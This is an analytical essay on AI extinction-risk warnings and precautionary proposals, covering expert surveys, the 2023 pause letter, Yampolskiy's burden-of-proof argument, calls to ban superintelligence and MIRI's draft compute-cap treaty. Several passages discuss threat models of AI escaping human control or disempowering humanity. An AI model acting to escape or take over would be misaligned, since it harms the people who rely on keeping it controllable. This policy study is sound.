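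Who chooses to take part can change the answers a great deal. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered an adapted version of the extinction question before the discussion began, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between these answers and earlier ones partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

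There is also no neutral way to decide who the experts are. People who build AI systems know the technology, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. People who study the dangers know those concepts, but many chose the field because they were already worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relied on this second group, and 269 of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Experts' estimates may also reflect professional habits. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes academic AI researchers as wary of speculation because earlier generations had promised too much and damaged the field's reputation. Some may give low risk estimates out of caution about forecasting rather than confidence in safety.

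Answers to the AI Impacts question ran from 0 to 100 percent, and the mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. The median is the right measure of what the typical researcher believes, but a rule based on expected impact would normally use something like the mean. Under such a rule, even 5 percent would justify enormous spending, so the spread matters less to someone who follows the Asilomar rule than to someone who wants the experts to agree before acting.

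### When worry is evidence

Expert worry is evidence of danger to the extent that experts would worry less if there were no danger. Suppose someone puts the chance that advanced AI is an extinction-level threat at 1 percent, and then learns how many researchers are concerned. If that much concern is twice as likely when the threat is real as when it isn't, the estimate should rise to about 2 percent, and if it is ten times as likely, to about 9 percent. If researchers would be just as worried either way, for instance because they read the same books and listen to one another, the estimate should stay at 1 percent.

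Agreement is therefore weaker evidence when the people who agree share their sources. Language models are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers to the AI Impacts question from 241 models, and the middle 90 percent of them fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human researchers. But developers train these models on much of the same human writing, so their answers are far from independent.

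The experts' interests complicate matters further. An executive who calls his own company's product potentially lethal seems to be speaking against his own interest. But Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that the statement served its makers' interests, since it made the technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. Hinton's signature is harder to attribute to self-interest, because he had left Google shortly before he signed.

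AI Impacts calls the forecasts it reports rough estimates that are often better answered with "urgent more dedicated analysis" than by acting on the exact figures. But it argues that they refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, and with it the assumption that AI is safe by default. The UCL team claims even less, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says such answers are valuable for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, not for their "predictive power".

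On either view, expert worry seems enough to justify research, outside testing and preparation, which do little harm if the worry is mistaken. It is a weak basis for a long prohibition, because a regulator deciding when to stop a particular project and when to let it resume needs to know what experts fear the system will do, and a percentage doesn't contain that information.

### Too vague, or vague on purpose

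Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Meyer pointed out that the 22-word extinction-risk statement had hardly any more nuance. The practical objection is that nobody can break such a promise, since a government that spends a little on AI safety and a company that trains its next model on schedule can both say they treat extinction risk as a priority.

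Other critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender, objected that it drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

By listing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, the signatories gave an uncertain risk the standing of established ones, although whether AI belongs with them was the question at issue. Pandemics have killed millions of people and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, so nobody has to show that these dangers exist. A defender can fairly answer that neither pandemics nor nuclear war has ever caused extinction, so the worst case is a matter of judgement for all three, but that doesn't give a reason to think that AI could cause extinction.

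One signatory, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, gave a reason that resembles the asbestos story. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that people would deal with one such problem in time. But when climate scientists gave those warnings, they already had a well-understood physical mechanism and decades of measurements.

The organisers answer the charge of vagueness by saying that they never meant to write a policy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that a longer text might have buried the message and that "people might object to small details". The preamble, which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that experts can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement aims to "open up discussion". The statement did make a shared concern public. Before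 it, someone could plausibly say that the heads of the leading AI companies dismissed the danger.

A problem arises when others use the 2023 statement to support more than it says. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the statement and the AI Impacts survey in its case for a halt. The citations support the claim that many experts see a danger, but they don't show that those experts want a halt, which the statement does not mention.

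### Yampolskiy and the burden of proof

Two years before the statement, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew a much stronger conclusion in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He argued that developers have to establish that AI is safe, both at release and for as long as it operates, and that safety researchers do not have to show that it may be dangerous. He added that even if the worried researchers are a small minority, their number is not evidence of how much harm AI could do.

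Almost every technology has some qualified critics, so it would be hard to defend a rule that a worried minority is enough to shift the burden of proof, though readers could easily infer one from these points. Yampolskiy mentions continental drift and quantum mechanics as cases where most scientists were wrong at first, but many dissenting minorities have also been mistaken. And if scientific facts are "not subject to a vote", a large number of worried experts proves no more than a small one. Yet Yampolskiy cites open letters with thousands of signatures as a sign of consensus.

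He argues for the burden by analogy with "any other product or service", whose maker has to show that it is safe. His remark about minorities only answers the objection that most AI researchers are not worried. That objection has since become much weaker, because at least half of the respondents in 2023 put the risk at 5 percent or more.

The analogy works for medicines, which companies cannot sell until a regulator has seen evidence of safety, but not for most products, which go on sale without prior approval. Makers of those products are responsible for the damage afterwards, though Yampolskiy notes that software companies usually disclaim even that responsibility. Whether AI should be treated like a medicine or like a word processor depends on how dangerous it is, so the analogy depends on the second premise as much as the 2023 statement does.

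Yampolskiy's standard of proof is also inconsistent. He says developers should show that their AI will be safe "regardless of its capability, customization, learning, domain of utilization or duration of use", which would keep every advanced system off the market. He concedes that this is a very high standard, comparable to proving that a pit bull is safe with everyone, and that the best anyone can hope for is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", a standard that nearly every system would meet.

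A more promising idea in the paper is Yampolskiy's suggestion of "impartial juries". Because AI developers and safety researchers both have biases, the jurors would be scientists from outside the field, whose only task would be to evaluate the evidence for a particular claim. A worried minority could then bring a case without winning a vote among its colleagues, and the burden would move to developers only if the jury found the evidence good enough.

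## A temporary halt with a reversed burden: the 2023 pause letter

The pause letter came out two months before the extinction-risk statement, which names a harm but no remedy. The letter has a remedy, a standard of proof and a duration, though these three fit together badly. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

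According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff drafted the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, and the remaining signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

The letter's principle is strongly precautionary and uses the standard of proof from criminal law, "beyond a reasonable doubt." But the proposed halt was short, would have affected only a few companies, and could have ended before anyone met that standard.

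### The harms and the condition

The institute presented the harms as four questions about what people should allow: machines spreading propaganda, the automation of all jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humans, and the risk of losing control of civilisation. Because these were questions, signatories didn't have to commit to a probability for any of the harms, so someone who worried only about jobs and someone who feared extinction could both sign. But the questions also leave the letter without a harm threshold. Mass unemployment is very different from the end of human control, and the text doesn't specify whether unemployment alone would be bad enough to stop a system.

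The institute added that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. This argument is more about democracy than precaution, because it would apply to the automation of all jobs even if everyone knew exactly what the effects would be.

The evidential trigger is low. The institute claimed that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, "not even their creators", could understand, predict or reliably control. This makes ignorance about a system a reason to stop, much as it is in the World Charter for Nature. The institute did cite 12 works of research on the dangers, ranging from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to a 2021 critique of large language models whose authors objected to the letter.

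The letter's main condition is that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. This is stricter than an ordinary strong precautionary rule because it would exclude a harmless but useless system, though it is milder in allowing some risk if that risk is manageable. The institute didn't specify who "we" are or who has to supply the evidence. In practice, the burden falls on whoever wants to build a system, because it stays unbuilt unless someone makes a good case for it.

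The confidence must also "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Under the letter, development waits until people have that confidence, whereas the Asilomar principles, one of which the letter quotes, call for more safety work as the expected impact grows but let development continue in the meantime.

The institute did not say how quickly the required confidence should increase with the potential harm. Suppose 99 percent confidence is enough for a system that would kill 100 people if it failed. The expected loss is then one death. Keeping it at one death for a system that could kill 8 billion people would require reducing the doubt to one in 8 billion, which no test could establish. A slower increase might be achievable, but it would mean a larger expected loss from the most dangerous systems.

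OpenAI had already written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of their computing power. The institute quoted the passage and replied, "We agree. That point is now." On those two measures, the institute and OpenAI disagreed mainly about timing.

### Safe beyond a reasonable doubt

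The pause is much narrower than the principle, since it would stop only the training of more powerful systems. Companies could keep selling, studying and improving the systems they had. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 ...*, pointed out that the institute had not explained how verification would work.

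The institute called on governments to "institute a moratorium" if the companies did not pause quickly, which would make a voluntary measure compulsory. It did not specify how long governments should wait for the companies, how long the moratorium should last or what would lift it.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts hold the prosecution to this standard because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. The letter places the burden on the side that wants to go ahead, which implies that delaying a harmless system is a smaller mistake than training a dangerous one.

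But jurors do not need certainty to convict. If 99 percent confidence is enough for them, and the institute meant the same standard, a system with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would pass. That would be strict for a chatbot that might spread falsehoods and very lax for a system that might escape human control. Readers can correct this by applying the clause that confidence must grow with a system's potential effects, although the institute did not connect that clause to this standard.

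In a footnote, the institute claimed "ample legal precedent" for its standard and cited the OECD principle that AI systems should not pose an unreasonable safety risk. The OECD Recommendation is not binding and is less demanding than the institute's standard. "Unreasonable risk" concerns the size of a danger, while "reasonable doubt" concerns how sure people are about it. Together, the two tests would require a developer to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. This is probably the most workable reading of the letter, and the developers of many ordinary systems could satisfy it.

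Another footnote lists technologies that society has paused before: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. These are poor precedents for a six-month halt, since eugenics, for example, was rejected with no plan to resume it once it was safe.

### Six months, or until it is safe

Suppose a laboratory stops training in March and works on the protocols in good faith, but in late September the auditors still have serious doubts. The confidence condition requires the laboratory to keep waiting, but it has already satisfied the pause clause, because six months have passed and the words "at least" allow a longer pause without requiring one.

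On one reading, the letter states a strong principle but proposes a weak measure, since its condition might take decades to meet and it asks for a pause of only half a year. On a more charitable reading, the pause only had to allow time to build the institutions that would apply the principle afterwards. The text gives some support to this second reading, since it also asks developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, certification, legal liability and the tracking of large computing facilities.

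The FAQ cites a precedent that supports the charitable reading. In the 1970s, biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because of possible hazards. At a conference at Asilomar in 1975, scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and wrote safety rules for others. The institute credits those rules with "huge progress in biotechnology".

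Elsewhere in the FAQ, though, the institute described a pause "for 6 months", without "at least". It mainly hoped that the competing companies would use the time to coordinate. It also admitted that the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so training could have resumed before the new institutions existed. The institute argued that a pause could help channel the political will to build them.

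The Future of Life Institute's April 12 policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), has a stricter version. The institute wrote that it had called for a pause "until" laboratories had protocols to ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which would mean the pause ended when that condition was met, not on a set date. But the paper concludes more modestly that its recommendations might not be fully achievable in six months, but that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations.

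| | Letter, March 22 | FAQ, March 31 | Policy paper, April 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least six months | Six months | At least six months, and until protocols ensure safety |
| Coverage | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Possibly training runs above a compute threshold | The riskiest and most resource-intensive experiments |
| Standard | Justified confidence; protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | None stated | Reasonable doubt for the pause; "appropriate measures" for certification |
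| Afterwards | Not stated | Governance work continues | Risk assessment before large training runs, certification before deployment |

The policy paper's recommendations are also weaker than the letter's principle. Accredited auditors would certify a high-risk system for deployment only if its developer could demonstrate "appropriate measures" against risk and disclosed any remaining risks "deemed tolerable". This is strong precaution because it forbids deployment until the developer has met the burden of proof, but the standard is well short of safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

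The recommendation for training is weaker still. Governments should make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on the "completion" of a comprehensive risk assessment, including a plan for minimising the risks. As written, a developer has to finish the assessment but doesn't have to show that the planned system is safe. The permanent rule for training would therefore have been a middle form of precaution, although the pause itself would have stopped training.

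The paper returns to the criminal-law standard in its proposal that financial advisers and lawyers should be able to show beyond a reasonable doubt that any AI system contributing to their decisions will observe duties of loyalty and care.

The charitable reading seems closer to what the institute intended, but it is only partly right, because the institutions in the policy paper would have applied a weaker rule than the letter's. A company would have faced six months without a very large training run, followed by whatever rules governments had managed to pass, and the first reading describes this better.

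### "More powerful than GPT-4"

There was no agreed measure of how powerful an AI model was, and the letter doesn't supply one. A rule about training also needs a measure that works before training starts, because developers can't fully test a model's abilities until they have trained it.

In the FAQ, the institute proposed using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for its power. A pause "could, for example" apply to training runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not published the compute used for GPT-4. The policy paper reproduces an outside estimate that GPT-4 used about eight times as much as the next-largest model. If the estimate was right, a rival could have trained a model with seven times the compute of anything but GPT-4 and still complied. The pause would have kept OpenAI from moving further ahead while letting rivals narrow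 the gap, though the institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

The institute also acknowledged in the policy paper that better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability. A fixed compute limit therefore permits increasingly capable models over time. This matters little in a six-month pause, but a lot if the pause lasts until systems are safe.

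Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported in April. He also objected, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), that the letter left out the "other things on top of GPT-4" that OpenAI was building, which raised safety issues. He probably meant plugins, which let the model use the internet and run code. An existing model can become more dangerous when a company connects it to new tools, and a rule about training larger models doesn't prevent that. The objection is a good one, but it supports a broader pause rather than no pause.

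Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. In May he told the US Senate that the company had no plans to do so in the next six months. Unless OpenAI, the company closest to the threshold, was training another model above it, it could have joined the pause without changing its schedule. Google was preparing a new model, Gemini, which The Decoder expected to be Google's most powerful yet. If Gemini was going to exceed GPT-4, the pause might have disrupted Google's plans more than OpenAI's.

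### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students working on a course project, asked some of the first signatories for their reasons. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. The 143 emails brought 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through a form.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted anybody who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes in the letter. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, job losses, the power of a few companies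 and the fact that nobody understood how the models worked.

They all agreed that AI development was moving too fast. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others hoped to reach regulators or the public. The engineer Alan Winfield thought regulators would make a difference, but a thousand signatures would not.

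The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that it was biased. It contains only people who signed early and were willing to explain themselves, perhaps because they had reservations, so it can't show what the tens of thousands of later signatories thought. But it does show that a signature is poor evidence of support for any particular clause, including the reasonable-doubt standard.

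When the students asked what should happen next, the answers covered almost the whole range from weak to strong precaution. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but thought regulators should be able to examine how companies train their models. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong regulation of industry but not of research. Vardi and Phillip Isola of MIT mentioned, with differing certainty, controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, who works on software quality, argued that even a 1 percent chance of AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to pursue it. If a jury could convict despite a 1 percent doubt, his rule is stricter than "beyond a reasonable doubt".

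Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, had not expected an immediate pause either. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. This helps to explain why so much of the remedy is loosely worded. A text meant to start a debate doesn't need the definition of power or the method of verification that a moratorium would.

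### Objections from both sides

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, discussed the proposal online in April 2023. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun compared the call for a delay to "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate products but not research and development.

LeCun accepted that governments should stop unsafe products from reaching the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft. He also said that OpenAI was no longer doing research but developing products, and that whether to stop product development was "a question". By that classification, the pause would have applied largely to the kind of work he was willing to see regulated. But he rejected a halt before there was a finished product to test.

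He also thought the discussion premature, arguing that people can't design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist and that nobody yet had a blueprint for human-level AI. Ng added that a six-month pause would hardly help when such AI was perhaps 50 years away. These arguments depend on human-level AI being far off, and someone who expects it within a few years has no reason to accept them. The comparison with cars also assumes that people can learn from the first accidents. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that with AI there might be a future "where you only have one shot at getting something right".

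When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun answered that a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed "real harm", as opposed to potential or imagined harm. This standard is preventive and leaves little room for precaution. Ng, by contrast, approved of the 1975 recombinant DNA rules because a modified virus could plausibly have escaped and infected people, but he saw no realistic way for AI to escape. He therefore accepted precaution in principle but disagreed with the institute about whether there was a plausible path to harm.

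Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, argued that a six-month pause would delay valuable innovations and was also too short to do much good. These objections are compatible if the next model's benefits would arrive immediately and the dangers are decades away. Otherwise, a delay too short to improve safety is probably also too short to do much harm to progress.

Ng's practical objection was that competing companies would not stop unless governments forced them to, and that government intervention would be even worse for competition and innovation. The institute believed that the companies would like a pause but felt pressure from their rivals, which a joint commitment would relieve. Ng was right that the companies would not stop voluntarily, but whether a compulsory pause would have been worse than none depends on how dangerous the systems are.

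Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent about 20 years warning the AI industry about superhuman AI, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He argued that making such a system safe could reasonably take 30 years or more, and that a fatal first attempt would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

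He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, without exceptions for governments or militaries. States would track every advanced chip sold, lower the limit on training compute as algorithms improved, and be prepared to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Like the letter's other critics, Yudkowsky saw that its remedy did not match its principle, and he proposed a far stronger remedy. His standard of safety was nevertheless lower than the institute's, since he asked only for AI that would not kill literally everyone. The halt would be so long because he thought nobody was close to achieving even that. His proposal hardly counts as precaution on Sandin's definition, which excludes measures against outcomes that people already consider highly probable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can accept the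 institute's principle and still reject his moratorium, particularly since enforcing it could itself start a war.

A defender of the letter could reply that even a short first pause would have shown that companies can stop together, making a longer one easier to arrange. Yudkowsky doubted that a short pause was part of any workable plan, but wrote that he would have supported such a plan if one existed.

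### After the six months

The companies did not pause training, and no government imposed a moratorium. After the six months, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, because the letter had made it normal to express deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm. He said its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

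By then the Future of Life Institute had made its burden of proof explicit. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recommended making deployment licences depend on "developers proving their systems are safe, secure, and ethical". The title describes the letter as expiring, although nobody had met its condition. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios he was now hopeful about "slowing down" development through a British summit on AI safety. He also pointed to China, where companies needed approval for products such as chatbots, as proof that governments could slow releases if they wanted to.

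By September, Tegmark had reversed the order of the steps. In March, the pause was meant to come first, to allow time to write safety standards. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter still thinks a pause is needed*, he later argued that agreeing on standards "will naturally cause the pause", because models more powerful than the existing ones would have to wait until they met the standards. He compared this to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. This version removes the conflict between the date and the condition, but it gives up the immediate halt, since nothing stops until governments have agreed on the standards and made them binding.

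A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) reported in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed a US executive order that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration by 28 countries at the British summit, and the European Parliament's approval of the EU's AI Act. The letter may have added to the pressure for these measures, but how much is hard to determine. The AI Act, for instance, was already in draft when the institute published the letter.

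Aguirre judged that the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned". Even companies that took safety seriously, he wrote, kept experimenting until their systems became clearly dangerous and only then considered a pause. He concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on them. The measures he listed included audited safety protocols, legal liability and public funding for safety research, but no pause.

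## A ban until safety is agreed: the calls to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time with no end date for the halt. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". The first signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety later put the number of signatures at over 50,000.

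### Prohibition as the default

A laboratory could have complied with the 2023 pause letter by waiting six months. The prohibition proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence has no end date, and it would stay in force if scientists never studied whether superintelligence can be built safely, or studied it and disagreed. Anyone who wants to build superintelligence would first have to bring about a scientific agreement that doesn't exist yet. This puts the burden of proof on developers and makes the Statement a case of strong precaution.

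The ban's standard of proof, scientific consensus, is also unusual. The pause letter required that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which a few outside auditors could have certified. A consensus requires most of a scientific field to accept the evidence, so a developer with a sound case might still need years to persuade its critics.

The Statement is narrower than the pause letter, however, because companies could go on training anything short of superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, stressed this limit in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He added that the Statement's loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts the ban would hardly affect development in that time.

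The second condition, public consent, is democratic rather than precautionary. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence would be safe, the prohibition would remain if most people didn't want it because it would take their jobs. The signatories didn't specify which public has to agree, or how to measure its agreement. A system built in California would affect people in Nigeria, who have no vote there. The condition also gives companies a reason to influence public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement, remembered hearing at OpenAI that "we need to sell the public on AGI".

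Signatories differed on how safe superintelligence would have to be. Bengio wanted systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Mowshowitz would accept a very low risk of everyone dying, though not today's risk. Stuart Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the requirement for public consent, and most people would use the word "ban" for a rule that forbids something until scientists and citizens approve it.

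### "Will" and "can"

In March 2026 Bengio, Bannon and about 900 other people signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer list of principles. It also calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is public buy-in and a scientific consensus that "it can be done safely and controllably"; the Statement uses "will" instead of "can".

The Declaration's "can" is about whether a safe method exists, while the Statement's "will" is about what developers actually do. Suppose researchers find a reliable way to build a controllable superintelligence, but it takes a year longer than the careless way. Most experts might then agree that a careful developer can do it safely, which would satisfy the Declaration. But if they expected even one company to skip the extra year, they couldn't agree that it will be done safely, and the Statement's prohibition would continue. To meet this stricter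 condition, governments would also need rules, inspections and security against theft good enough to convince the experts.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, gave a reason to prefer the stricter wording. He argued that even if "one brilliant scientist found a solution", only government intervention would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it.

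The drawback of "will" is that scientists would have to predict how companies and states will behave, and computer scientists have no special authority on that subject. The Declaration deals with careless developers in other clauses, including one on independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control. Its weaker exit condition therefore doesn't necessarily make the whole document weaker. But if a legislature copied only the sentence about superintelligence, the ban could end for everyone as soon as one safe method existed.

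### Who would have to agree

Neither text specifies which scientists count or how many of them make a broad consensus. The 2023 survey by AI Impacts gives a rough idea of how far away one was. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. If the respondents had been the judges, and each had approved at any chance below 10 percent, a very lax limit, between 49 and 62 percent would have approved. That is less than two thirds, and most people would expect a consensus to be larger still. At a limit of 1 percent, fewer than half would have approved, since the median answer was 5 percent.

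These researchers were judging future AI in general, and might be more optimistic about a particular project with strong safeguards. The choice of judges would also matter a great deal, because many of the people who know the newest models best work for companies that want to build the next ones. A standing panel that published its reasons, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would probably work better than a survey, although governments would then argue about who should sit on it.

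### What the polls asked

The institute released a poll of US adults with the Statement. According to Hardin, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Seventy-three percent supported robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's Max Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want American companies to develop superintelligence first under a few rules.

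A second poll, which accompanied the Declaration, surveyed 1,004 likely voters from web panels and weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Nine percent disagreed, and the other 22 percent did neither. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the error could be larger here because a web panel isn't a random sample.

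The Declaration's website also summarises the result as 69 percent who want superintelligence "prohibited until proven safe". The question didn't mention proof, which is a higher standard than consensus. It combined a ban with two conditions for lifting it, so a voter who never wants superintelligence and one who expects scientists to approve it next year could both agree. It also didn't mention anything people might lose by waiting.

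The polls are good evidence that few Americans want companies to build superintelligence without regard to what scientists think. They are weaker evidence of support for any particular law, and they don't show what people in other countries want. They also suggest that the two exit conditions are connected, since many people who now favour a ban might stop opposing development if scientists agreed that it was safe.

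### Conditional and permanent bans

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. That pause could end without evidence that the next model was safe, as long as the agency was ready to review it.

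A permanent ban on superintelligence goes beyond strong precaution, because showing that superintelligence is safe would not end it. Congress could still repeal it, and a conditional ban might last just as long, so the two may differ little in practice for decades. The main difference is that a conditional ban gives a company that wants to build superintelligence a reason to fund safety research, whereas under a permanent ban lobbying for repeal would help it more.

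Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, preferred a permanent ban, at least as a statement of values. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had asked that superintelligence never be built, and that the "until proven safe" part worried him. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought that part was a concession to people like Ball.

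In September 2026, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. The signatories included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They also wanted Britain to use its coming G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had just introduced a bill to prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

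Later that month, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". This is a low evidential trigger, because it does not require another serious incident. In his June article, Miotti had given two main reasons for urgency. No technical solution was in sight for keeping humans in control of AI much smarter than themselves, and a ban would become harder to enforce over time. Advanced chips come from a few companies, and satellites can detect large data centres, but better algorithms and smaller chips could make superintelligence cheap enough to build unnoticed.

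Miotti pointed to nuclear weapons as a precedent because nobody has used one in war since 1945. But several countries have acquired them since then, despite the nonproliferation treaty. Slowing their spread is still a partial success because owners can refrain from using them, but a similar record with superintelligence would be a failure if a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone.

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | What would end the ban |
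|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Consensus that development will be safe, and public buy-in |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Not defined | Consensus that development can be safe, and public buy-in |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Only a new law |
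| Draft treaty, 2025 | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Proven safety methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project |

### A treaty with numbers

The draft treaty in the table's last row, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the most detailed plan for carrying out a ban. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote it to describe what the Statement's prohibition "could look like in practice". Researchers had drafted similar rules before, for instance in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), but MIRI's draft also covers chips, inspections and research.

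Nobody can tell in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence, so the treaty limits training compute. It forbids new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. A run above 10^22 but below these ceilings needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that it uses only approved methods. Smaller runs need no permission.

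These limits are low enough that the treaty would have forbidden training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Companies could keep using the models they already had. MIRI's researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limits too high would be a worse mistake than setting them too low.

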